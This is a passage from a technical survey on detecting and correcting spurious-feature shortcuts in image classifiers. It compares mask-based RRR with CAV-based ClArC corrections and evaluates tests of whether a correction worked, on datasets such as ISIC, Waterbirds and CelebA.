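| Waterbirds, 100% | 39.6 / 57.2 | 74.0 / 58.0 | 78.1 / 68.5 |
| Waterbirds, 95% | 81.6 / 68.3 | 92.7 / 75.0 | 92.3 / 71.7 |
| TravelingBirds | 59.5 / 74.4 | 77.4 / 85.0 | 71.0 / 77.7 |
| Hard ImageNet | 96.2 / 36.6 | 96.8 / 40.1 | 97.1 / 33.6 |

Accuracy nearly doubled on the hardest version of Waterbirds, but accuracy gains did not always come with heatmaps that placed more relevance on the object. On Hard ImageNet, keeping 35% raised accuracy but moved relevance away from the object. On the 95% version of Waterbirds, a variant with masks at three stages raised accuracy to 90.7%, while the share of relevance on the bird fell to 63.0%.

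Alshami and colleagues argue that the masks show exactly what causes a prediction. This is true of positions in the feature grid but less true of pixels, because a kept position on the bird can still contain information about the surrounding water.

They suggest that a network with room for only a few features will choose the most dependable ones. Another possibility is that limiting the area favours compact features over spread-out ones. That would help the network ignore a background of water or forest, but a plaster or a timestamp is also compact and would fit easily into a quarter of the image. The datasets in these experiments mostly pair objects with misleading backgrounds, so they do not show whether AIM would ignore a small artefact that predicts the label. In that case, a bias mask would help by marking which of two compact features to ignore.

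## Spurious features that no mask can mark

Training with a bias mask works only if the spurious feature has pixels of its own. A change in brightness affects every pixel, and a missing plaster has no pixels. Researchers can often correct a network for such features through the CAV instead, which requires a label for each image but no mask. However, the correction can damage features that the network needs.

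### Properties of the whole image

Pahde and colleagues brightened 10% of the chest radiographs that showed an enlarged heart and trained three networks on the resulting dataset. When they brightened every test image, the rate of false diagnoses among radiographs without an enlarged heart rose from 7% to 58% for VGG16 and from 12% to 97% for a vision transformer. An accurate mask of the brightness would cover the entire radiograph, including the heart.

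Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety*, tried RRR with such a mask on hand radiographs, where brightness correlated with the child's age. VGG16's accuracy on brightened images was 49.8% both with and without the penalty. They also hid a text message in the least significant bits of skin images, a change that people can hardly see. A mask of the full image raised accuracy on the altered images only from 34.9% to 42.8%.

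Part of the problem is that RRR squares each pixel's gradient before summing, so a diffuse feature incurs little penalty. Suppose each of 50,000 pixels has a gradient of 0.001. Raising every pixel by one unit changes the output by about 50, but the penalty is only 50,000 · 0.001² = 0.05. Raising the 100 pixels of a plaster by one unit, each with a gradient of 0.1, changes the output by only about 10, yet the penalty is 1. If the mask covered the full image, increasing λ would probably suppress the bones long before the brightness.

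Cameras and image software also leave traces throughout an image. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Shortcuts* that these traces correlate with what the image shows. For example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. They tested whether networks learn such correlations by randomly assigning one of 22 JPEG compression settings to each ImageNet class and varying how many images received their class's setting. The stronger the correlation, the more the compression interfered with recognition. At the strongest correlation, images from two classes clustered by compression setting in a plot of their activations, with the classes almost completely mixed.

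Blurring images, changing their colours and converting them to greyscale during training made networks less sensitive to the traces. For networks that were already trained, the researchers added a linear layer, trained to stop a second classifier from predicting the compression setting. This required a label for each image's setting, which they had because they recompressed the images themselves. The layer also reduced sensitivity to traces it was not trained on.

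### Amounts and overlaps

A spurious feature can also be an amount, such as how much tissue an image contains. Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images*, cut large microscope images into patches and labelled a patch as tumour if even one pixel showed tumour tissue. Most tumour patches contained a lot of tissue, while patches without tumour were mostly empty background. A network could therefore do well by estimating the amount of tissue in a patch. A mask of the tissue is easy to make, but it would also cover the tumour.

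They divided the patches into those with little tissue and those with much, then split each set by label to get four groups. Each training step compares the gradient from an ordinary batch with the gradient from a more balanced one, then moves further in the direction of the difference. With the threshold at 10% tissue, accuracy on the worst group rose from 73.5% to 80.9%, while average accuracy across the two classes fell by 1.4 points. At 3%, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.5% to 76.4%, and the average fell by 4.3 points.

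Other features have a clear outline but overlap the evidence. If a hair lies across a lesion, an accurate mask of the hair also covers places where the lesion's texture and edge matter. Features can also overlap in the network's activations. For example, Pahde and colleagues note that a network may represent colour patterns that indicate a certain lesion together with natural variation in skin tone. A mask cannot separate the two because they are properties of the same pixels.

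### Absences

A network can also recognise a class by what is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation. For example, evidence for "Irish setter" may include the absence of snouts typical of other breeds. A heatmap of a setter photograph can't highlight this evidence because those snouts aren't in the image.

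One experiment tested how this affects training with masks by adding coloured patches to every benign image in an ISIC training set and to none of the malignant ones. The first version penalised the patch's contribution to the "benign" score. The network could still treat a missing patch as evidence of cancer, so a second version also penalised the patch's effect on the "malignant" score. The table gives accuracy averaged over the two classes and five training runs.

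| Training | No patches in test images | Patches only on malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on the "benign" score | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Penalty on both scores | 0.81 | 0.59 |

With the penalty on the "benign" score alone, the network recognised only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch beside them. Penalising both scores raised this to 43%. A network trained without any patches also reached 0.81 on patch-free images, but some of the shortcut seems to have remained, given the 0.59.

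When the spurious feature is the absence of an object, a mask can still help if the object appears in images of another class and the penalty applies to the right output. Standard RRR uses a log probability, which depends on the scores of both classes, so it may already partly cover this case. The cosine version uses only the predicted class's score and could miss it.

### Correcting through the CAV

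Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that use the artefact's CAV to correct a network in its *latent space*, the activation space of one of its layers.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) removes the artefact's direction from the activations whenever the network makes a prediction. It requires no further training. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, in *Reactive Model Correction*, write the removal as

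a′ = a − (h·(a − z)) h

Here a is the image's activations, h is the CAV scaled to length one, and z is the mean activation of images without the artefact. Suppose h = (0.8, −0.6) and z = (1, 2), which has a bias score of −0.4. An image with a plaster has a = (4, 1) and a bias score of 2.6. P-ClArC subtracts the difference of 3 times h, or 3 · (0.8, −0.6), which leaves (1.6, 2.8). The new bias score is −0.4, the same as the average for images without a plaster.

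Augmentive ClArC (a-ClArC) instead moves every training image's activations along h to the average level of images with the artefact during fine-tuning. The direction then no longer helps to predict the label, so the later layers can learn to ignore it. In the 2023 experiment with inserted text, this kind of correction hardly changed the heatmaps.

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) applies the idea of RRR to activations instead of pixels. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

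penalty = (∇ₐf · h)²

where ∇ₐf is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the activations. With the same h, a gradient of (0.5, −0.5) gives (0.4 + 0.3)² = 0.49. A gradient of (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.48 − 0.48)² = 0, so the network can keep using both channels as long as their effects cancel along h. The layers up to the CAV stay frozen during this training, because h might otherwise stop representing the artefact.

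RR-ClArC can also target a single class. Dreyer and colleagues inserted timestamps into ImageNet photographs of the tench, a fish. Correcting the network with P-ClArC or a-ClArC made it worse at recognising digital clocks, scoreboards and other classes for which similar features are legitimate. RR-ClArC and RRR avoided this by penalising only the score for "tench".

The latent penalty might also help when the spurious feature is an absence. In an image without a plaster, the mask is blank, but there is still a gradient along the plaster's direction in latent space. An experiment like the one with coloured patches could test whether penalising that gradient is enough.

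### Results for brightness

In the experiment with brightened chest radiographs, Pahde and colleagues compared three corrections. One was a *reactive* version of P-ClArC, which acts only under a chosen condition, such as when the CAV indicates that the artefact is present. Each cell gives accuracy on the original test images, then on test images that were all brightened.

| Correction | VGG16 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
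|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 / 0.53 | 0.81 / 0.44 | 0.80 / 0.25 |
| P-ClArC | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.32 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.32 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.80 / 0.31 |

RR-ClArC nearly closed the gap in VGG16 and ResNet50 without lowering accuracy on the original images. None of the methods narrowed the gap much in the transformer.

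The results for hand radiographs were similar. RR-ClArC raised VGG16's accuracy on brightened images from 49.8% to 77.7%, while P-ClArC reached 77.4% and a-ClArC 69.0%. In EfficientNet-B0, P-ClArC lowered accuracy from 44.3% to 35.1%, whereas RR-ClArC raised it to 70.3%.

### Collateral damage

P-ClArC can badly reduce a network's accuracy on clean images. When Pahde and colleagues used it to correct VGG16 for the inserted microscope border, accuracy on clean ISIC 2019 images fell from 0.85 to 0.42, while the reactive version kept it at 0.84. Both versions raised accuracy on images with the border about equally, from 0.25 to 0.58 and 0.59.

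The removal is harmless only if nothing else varies along the artefact's direction. Suppose a pale patch of skin also activates the first channel in the earlier example, so that an image without a plaster has activations (3, 2). P-ClArC changes them to (1.72, 2.96), although there is no plaster to remove. Bareeva and colleagues found this kind of overlap in a ResNet18 trained on ISIC images, where clean images with pale skin or white patches scored highly on the direction for light reflections.

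They then removed the directions for reflections, plasters and skin markers together. ResNet18's accuracy on the original images fell from 83.3% to 61.0%, and EfficientNet-B0's fell from 85.3% to 51.5%. When they applied removal only if a classifier detected an artefact and the network predicted a class associated with it, accuracy was 83.0% for ResNet18 and 84.4% for EfficientNet-B0.

The accuracy lost by removing a spurious feature depends on the condition that triggers the removal. Using images of computer-generated birds, the researchers trained ResNet18 to predict class 1 whenever a green box appeared, but ordinary birds of class 1 also scored highly on the direction representing the box. Applying P-ClArC to every image to remove this direction lowered accuracy on clean images from 98.8% to 40.1%. Applying it only when the network predicted class 1 did not help, because those were the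 images the removal damaged. Applying it only when a classifier detected the box gave 97.6% accuracy.

A condition can also prevent a necessary correction. When every ISIC test image contained a reflection, P-ClArC raised VGG16's accuracy from 20.1% to 56.8%, but the version with both conditions reached only 27.4%. Even when the reactive method correctly acts on an image that contains the artefact, it can remove useful information.

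RR-ClArC usually does less damage than P-ClArC because the later layers can learn to use other evidence. For the message hidden in skin images, EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 78.7% with RR-ClArC and to 19.7% with P-ClArC.

### When a mask is worth making

Researchers can choose between RRR and RR-ClArC when an artefact has a definite location. The table adds RR-ClArC and the vision transformer to Pahde and colleagues' 2025 results for RRR with exact reference masks. Each cell gives accuracy on the biased test images, first for the microscope border and then for the timestamp.

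| Network | No correction | RRR | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.25 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.96 | 0.64 / 0.95 |
| ResNet50 | 0.28 / 0.62 | 0.51 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.96 |
| Vision transformer | 0.27 / 0.42 | 0.59 / 0.54 | 0.31 / 0.42 |

RR-ClArC, the CAV-based correction, did much better than RRR in ResNet50, where even a perfect mask would not have been worth the effort of making. RRR was better in the transformer and, for the border, in VGG16. But which method does better doesn't depend only on the network. For the timestamps in ImageNet photographs, Dreyer and colleagues found that RR-ClArC raised VGG16's accuracy from 43.5% to 62.6%, compared with 49.6% for RRR with exact masks.

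The transformer's result for the border shows how a latent correction can fail. RR-ClArC reduced the average sensitivity along the CAV from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy rose only from 0.27 to 0.31. The network evidently still got information about the border through other directions. The frozen layers may also have contributed to the failure. The researchers fitted the CAV near the output when ranking and locating artefacts in the transformer. If they did the same here, RR-ClArC could retrain very little of the network. RRR does not need to freeze any layers.

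Computed masks can do about as well as the CAV. In CelebA, photographs of men in suits made collars a cue for non-blond hair. Dreyer and colleagues had no reference masks of the collars, so they made masks by thresholding concept heatmaps and used them for RRR. The table gives the percentage accuracy on photographs with collars.

| Network | No correction | RRR, computed masks | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
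| VGG16 | 82.8 | 91.2 | 92.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 58.3 | 74.7 | 75.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 58.3 | 75.6 | 77.6 |

This is encouraging for computed masks, since collars are a natural feature rather than an inserted one. But anyone who has computed such a mask already has the CAV, which RR-ClArC can use directly. RR-ClArC also adds less to VGG16's training time, about 20% compared with 73% for RRR.

If the only goal is to correct the network, it therefore makes sense to try RR-ClArC first and make masks if it falls short. The strongest evidence for masks so far comes from the transformer, but the RRR results there used exact masks, and the 2025 experiments did not test computed masks.

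Neither approach removes the need for labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with other corrections when data were scarce and very few images broke the spurious correlation. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent method adds generated images, changed just enough to flip the network's prediction, and does not need labels for the spurious feature. The ClArC methods need these labels, which were hard to obtain with SpRAy when the feature was complex or the exceptions were very rare. With so few exceptions in the validation set, choosing settings such as λ was also unreliable.

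## Using masks to test whether a correction worked

A corrected network can do well on ordinary test images and still rely on the artefact, and a successful correction may even lower accuracy on those images. Masks let researchers test this reliance more directly. They can measure how much of a prediction comes from the artefact, paste the artefact into images where it misleads, or alter the pixels it covers.

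### Artefact relevance before and after

The procedure compares two networks on the same images:

1. Take test images that contain the artefact, along with their masks.
2. Compute each image's heatmap for the diagnosis with the uncorrected network, and record the share of relevance inside the mask.
3. Do the same with the corrected network.
4. Compare the two averages.

The heatmap has to explain the diagnosis, since a concept heatmap would stay bright even after a successful correction. The uncorrected network should get the same amount of extra training without the penalty, so that the penalty is the only difference.

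In 2023, Pahde and colleagues measured the percentage of relevance on each artefact while correcting VGG16 for skin markers, plasters and rulers in turn. The table gives the results.

| Corrected so far | Skin markers | Plasters | Rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4 | 45.5 | 24.2 |
| Markers | 13.1 | 35.0 | 21.3 |
| Markers and plasters | 12.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| All three | 14.6 | 15.7 | 8.5 |

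The share of relevance on plasters fell by about two thirds, but accuracy on images with pasted plasters rose by only three points. A large fall in relevance does not guarantee a large change in the network's predictions.

### Pasting the artefact onto clean images

A biased test set measures those predictions directly. For a real artefact, Pahde and colleagues built one as follows:

1. Use thresholded concept heatmaps to cut artefacts out of the images that contain them.
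2. Paste a randomly chosen one into each test image, whatever its class.
3. Compare the accuracy of the corrected and uncorrected networks on these images and on the originals.

An artefact that the researchers inserted themselves needs no cutting out, since they can simply insert it again.

Overall accuracy can stay high even when a spurious feature causes many errors in one class. In Pahde and colleagues' 2025 electrocardiogram experiment, adding static noise to every test recording lowered accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.94. But the rate of false diagnoses of the heart condition associated with the noise rose from 0% to 43%. The data cover 23 conditions, so errors in one barely affect overall accuracy.

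*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses a more specific measure, the *spurious score*. The researchers take clean images that the network does not assign to the artefact's class, add the artefact, and measure the share that switch to that class. If 200 of 1,000 images switch, the score is 0.2. Because each image is compared with its own clean version, mistakes the network would have made anyway do not count as shortcut use.

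Pasting the artefact into images of other classes tests only whether it misleads the network there. The network may also fail on images of the artefact's own class when the artefact is missing. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) measured both effects after adding a patch to some of the dogs in a training set. The more dogs had the patch, the worse the network did on ships with the patch and on dogs without it. A complete test of a correction would include both kinds of image.

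### Noise in core and spurious regions

Singla and Feizi designed a test for photographs with masks of both the object and its surroundings, which they had obtained from single neurons. They add random noise z to an image x in proportion to a soft mask m:

x + σ(z ∘ m)

Here σ sets the strength of the noise. The test then has three steps:

1. Add noise to the spurious region of each image in a class and measure the loss of accuracy.
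2. Do the same for the core region.
3. Compare the losses. A network that relies on the object should lose more accuracy when the noise is on the object.

They chose noise because the networks had never seen blacked-out regions during training, so the unfamiliar black shape itself might have lowered accuracy. Mild noise also leaves the content visible, which limits the harm from an inaccurate mask. They expected predictions to stay the same at σ = 0.25, the setting they used for individual features.

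For many classes, noise in a spurious region lowered accuracy more than noise in a core region did. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the images of the class "drake", a male duck. Noise in any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise in a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6%. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, the accuracy loss from noise in at least one spurious feature exceeded the loss from noise in some core feature by 20% or more.

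They also merged each image's masks and tested four networks over all the classes. Noise in the spurious regions reduced accuracy about as much as noise in the core regions, at every noise level and in every network. A class's ordinary accuracy did not predict how much its accuracy would fall. The classes "triumphal arch" and "ostrich" both started at 100%, but with strong noise in the spurious regions (σ = 2), accuracy was about 40% for arches and almost zero for ostriches.

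A mask of a lake covers more pixels than a mask of a duck's head, so the spurious region may receive more noise. Singla and Feizi repeated the single-feature test with similar average amounts of noise and found similar trends. Some spurious masks also overlap the object, which is harder to correct for because noise added to the wires also lands on the cougar.

One can check a correction by running the test before and after it and looking for a smaller loss in the spurious regions. A smaller loss is weaker evidence that the correction worked if the correction itself trained the network on noisy surroundings.

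### When relevance and accuracy disagree

The same correction can pass one test and fail another. The table shows five of the 2023 results for inserted text, as percentages before and after correction. In a-ClArC, the network trains with every image's activations moved along the artefact's CAV.

| Images and network | Correction | Artefact relevance | Accuracy on biased images |
|---|---|---|---|
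| Skin, EfficientNet-B0 | a-ClArC | 63.9 → 65.6 | 30.2 → 79.4 |
| Skin, VGG16 | RRR | 76.3 → 12.0 | 19.1 → 32.4 |
| Skin, ResNet-18 | RRR | 37.6 → 16.9 | 35.6 → 75.7 |
| Hands, VGG16 | a-ClArC | 57.5 → 47.2 | 13.6 → 64.7 |
| Hands, EfficientNet-B0 | a-ClArC | 69.1 → 24.7 | 60.3 → 64.9 |

For the network in the first row, a-ClArC gave the highest accuracy of the corrections tested, but relevance did not fall. On the hand radiographs, the same method and network produced a large fall in relevance and a small gain in accuracy. So the two measures do not always disagree in the same way for a-ClArC.

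Pahde and colleagues suggest that a-ClArC leaves relevance high because it does not penalise the use of the artefact and only encourages the network to develop other strategies. For example, suppose the text originally adds 6 to the melanoma score and nothing to the others, but after correction adds 6 to every score. The text would still contribute as much to the melanoma score, so its relevance would stay high, but it would no longer affect which class scores highest. During a-ClArC training, the artefact's direction has the same average level for every image, so a constant contribution of this kind would do no harm and training would do little to remove it. A heatmap of the difference between two class scores would test this explanation, because equal contributions cancel.

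Another possibility is that heatmaps highlight conspicuous objects whether or not the network uses them. Adebayo and colleagues found signs of this in networks with spurious scores below 0.1. When they added a hospital tag to hand radiographs, these networks' heatmaps scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to a map showing only the tag, on a scale where unrelated images score near 0 and identical ones score 1. But they used gradient-based heatmaps, while Pahde and colleagues used LRP. In the same EfficientNet-B0, retraining the same final layers with RRR lowered the text's relevance to 24.6%, so LRP did not have to highlight the text. Erasing the text and checking whether the class scores change would show whether the heatmap is misleading.

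The network might also still depend on the text in a way that the biased test set can't be used to detect, because every image in that set contains the text. Accuracy on the original images was 87.3% after correction, down from 90.8%, so the network also works without the text. But accuracy can be similar with and without the text even if many individual predictions change. Comparing the predictions for each image with and without the text would show whether they do.

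In the second row, relevance improved far more than accuracy. RRR penalises gradients inside a mask, so it may be especially good at improving a score based on relevance inside a mask. The pasted test is more direct evidence of whether a plaster will change someone's diagnosis, and relevance mainly helps to explain its result.

In 2025, Pahde and colleagues added a measure that needs no mask at test time. The *TCAV score* is the share of images with the artefact in which moving the activations along the CAV would raise the class score. They report its distance from 0.5, so zero should mean no consistent effect. This measure does not always settle whether a correction worked. Training VGG16 with exact timestamp masks almost fully restored its accuracy on biased images and cut artefact relevance from 0.26 to 0.06, but the TCAV distance fell only from 0.34 to 0.30. The score depends on how many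 images respond in each direction, not on how strongly they respond, so a tiny remaining sensitivity can look like a large one.

The test result also depends on which class score is used. When Hesse and colleagues penalised only a coloured patch's contribution to "benign", the heatmap for "malignant" still showed the patch as evidence against cancer. Computing artefact relevance for every class and keeping the negative values would have revealed this.

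### Overlap scores for auditing a model

Researchers can also use masks to audit an uncorrected network. Marani and colleagues tested whether heatmaps of biased networks fall on spurious features. For CelebA portraits, they calculated the IoU of thresholded Grad-CAM heatmaps with the hair (the core region) and with the face (which contains the cues to gender).

The heatmaps overlapped significantly more with the face in images that break the correlation between blond hair and gender, such as those of blond men, than in images that follow it. Comparing groups of images is safer than comparing the face and hair IoUs within one image, because the face and the hair differ in size.

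Marani and colleagues then kept only the highlighted regions of each image and passed them to existing methods that search for groups of images a classifier handles badly. For the best of these methods, the share of correct images among the top ten in each group rose from 55.0% to 60.0%, from 60.8% to 66.7% and from 61.0% to 65.0% on three versions of the NICO++ dataset. The gains are modest, but they suggest the highlighted regions contain useful information about the bias.

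Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, avoid the threshold. They scale two maps, A and B, so that the values of each add up to 1, then calculate

Attention-IoU = Σ AB / Σ ((A + B) / 2)²

with both sums running over all positions. Identical maps score 1 and maps that don't overlap score 0. The *mask score* compares a heatmap with a mask of a feature. The *heatmap score* compares the heatmaps for two labels, such as "wearing lipstick" and "male", and needs no mask.

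Attention-IoU values run higher than ordinary IoU values. Two masks of equal size that share half their area have an IoU of 0.33 but an Attention-IoU of 0.67. Even a moderate score may mean little, because a heatmap spread evenly over an image would score 0.5 against a bird that covers a fifth of it.

Serianni and colleagues checked the mask score on Waterbirds by training 20 networks at each level of correlation between bird and background. As the share of birds on their usual background rose from 50% to 100%, the mask score for the bird fell by 42%, from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst group fell by 74%, from 0.81 to 0.21. The score therefore follows the bias but doesn't measure its size, although they describe the two declines as almost exactly proportional.

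Across 17 CelebA attributes, the mask score and worst-group accuracy were not strongly related. "Wearing lipstick" had fairly high worst-group accuracy but a low mask score, because the networks also used the eyes, nose and hair. Its heatmap score with "male" was 0.94, the highest of any attribute.

A high heatmap score does not always indicate bias. "Eyeglasses" scored 0.86 with "male", although the two labels have a correlation of only 0.26. Serianni and colleagues trained separate networks to predict gender from faces with and without glasses. The networks trained on faces with glasses relied mainly on the mouth, presumably because the glasses hid the useful features around the eyes. The original networks had therefore used different features in the same place, and a score based on location cannot tell those features apart.

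Weakening the correlation between wavy hair and gender in the training images lowered the heatmap score. Doing the same for blond hair made no significant difference, so some unlabelled feature may link blond hair to gender. A correction that only rebalances the two labels could miss that feature.

### Pasted artefacts can hide real evidence

A pasted plaster may cover part of the lesion, and Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that this limits comparisons between biased and original test images. A remaining gap in accuracy between the two sets therefore does not prove that the network still uses the shortcut. The problem is smaller when comparing two networks on the same biased images, since both lose the same evidence.

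Nauta and colleagues left out images in which the plaster would cover the lesion and used synthetic skin as a control, and both precautions help here. A network trained without the artefact, like their second one, is also a useful comparison, because an unfamiliar object can cause errors by itself.

Noise and erasure have a similar problem, because the replacement pixels can themselves affect the network. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* used two families of replacement, which gave opposite results wherever it applied both. It requires a heatmap to beat the best trivial control under more than one kind of change. The same rule would suit tests of corrections.

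Testing one artefact at a time can also miss a shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) trained networks on images with four inserted shortcuts. When only one shortcut indicated the wrong class, accuracy mostly stayed at 93% or higher because the other three still indicated the right one. The reliance became visible when two were wrong together. A skin classifier that uses plasters, rulers and ink might similarly pass a separate test for each.

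### Masks made by the network under test

A mask made from the biased network may omit parts of the artefact that the corrected network uses. Suppose a mask covers only the left half of a ruler. Before correction, the left half holds 30% of the relevance and the right half 10%. After training with this mask, the left half holds 5% and the right half 35%. The relevance inside the mask has fallen from 30% to 5%, but the whole ruler still holds 40%. Using the same mask to cut out the ruler and paste it into test images would repeat the error, because only the left half would be pasted.

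This objection applies to the 2023 results on real artefacts, because Pahde and colleagues used computed masks for both training and testing. Their 2025 experiments with inserted artefacts avoid it by measuring relevance inside exact reference masks. In VGG16, the computed masks of the microscope border matched the reference masks poorly, but training with the heatmaps still lowered relevance in the whole dark area from 0.45 to 0.09, so the network had not simply shifted its reliance to the parts that the heatmaps missed. Training with the exact masks lowered relevance to 0.05.

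In ResNet50, where RRR worked less well, relevance on the border stayed at 0.55 after training with heatmaps and fell only to 0.53 with exact masks. For a real artefact, the simplest safeguard is to have someone outline it in a small set of test images. Another safeguard is to fit a new CAV in the corrected network and check whether its concept heatmaps highlight anything outside the old masks.

The network can also start relying on an artefact that has no mask. *Peel, Don't Whack* tried all 16 ways of choosing which of its four shortcuts to correct. For 13 of them, accuracy on the worst group stayed at the floor, because the real feature was weaker than any single shortcut. The only incomplete selection that clearly helped left out the weakest shortcut, and its worst-group accuracy was only 22.1%.

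### Artefacts that nobody suspected

All these tests require someone to know about the artefact. Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when nobody does. They trained some networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and compared them with normal networks on hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. They used three measures of heatmap similarity:

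- **Known Spurious Signal Detection** compares the shortcut network's heatmap for an image with the artefact to an ideal map that marks only the artefact. A high value is good.
- **Cause for Concern** compares the heatmaps of the shortcut network and the normal network for images without the artefact. A high value means that an inspector would see nothing unusual.
- **False Alarm** compares the two networks' heatmaps for images with the artefact. A high value means that the normal network also appears to use it.

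The table gives the results for the tag in hand radiographs.

| Heatmap method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The heatmaps located the tag fairly well when it was present, but they located the blur poorly even when the researchers knew about it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot reliably reveal an unknown artefact. The middle column supports this less clearly than the others, because the researchers describe values between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity. For three of the methods, the two networks' heatmaps did differ on clean images, but an auditor usually has only one network, and a difference in its heatmaps would not necessarily reveal a tag that is absent from the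 image.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Classifiers that used a shortcut received a median rating of 4 without explanations. When participants were not warned about possible artefacts, the median was 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. When they were warned, only those who saw concept scores rejected the classifiers, with a median rating of 2.

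Testing a correction is the easier case because the artefact is already known. The study recommends using images that contain the artefact and explaining the class that the artefact predicted before the correction. The objection applies more strongly to any claim that a network has no other shortcuts.

Later results are mixed. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, added a small white square to the top left corner of every training image of a car. The brightest point of the resulting shortcut network's Grad-CAM heatmap fell on the square in 100% of test images that had it, and on the same corner in 92% of those that didn't. For a simpler gradient heatmap, the figures were 96% and 56%. An auditor might notice so many heatmaps highlighting an empty corner, but only because the square was always in the same position.

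*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* traces a mistake back to the training images that contributed most to it, and to the pixels responsible. This can reveal a patch in the training data, although its test began with ships that already had the patch. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* looks for patterns across a whole dataset. It divides images into regions, ranks the regions by average relevance, and compares the ranking with those from two other networks, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict a suspected attribute. The method works without anyone recognising the shortcut in an image, but it still requires someone to suspect the attribute and label it.
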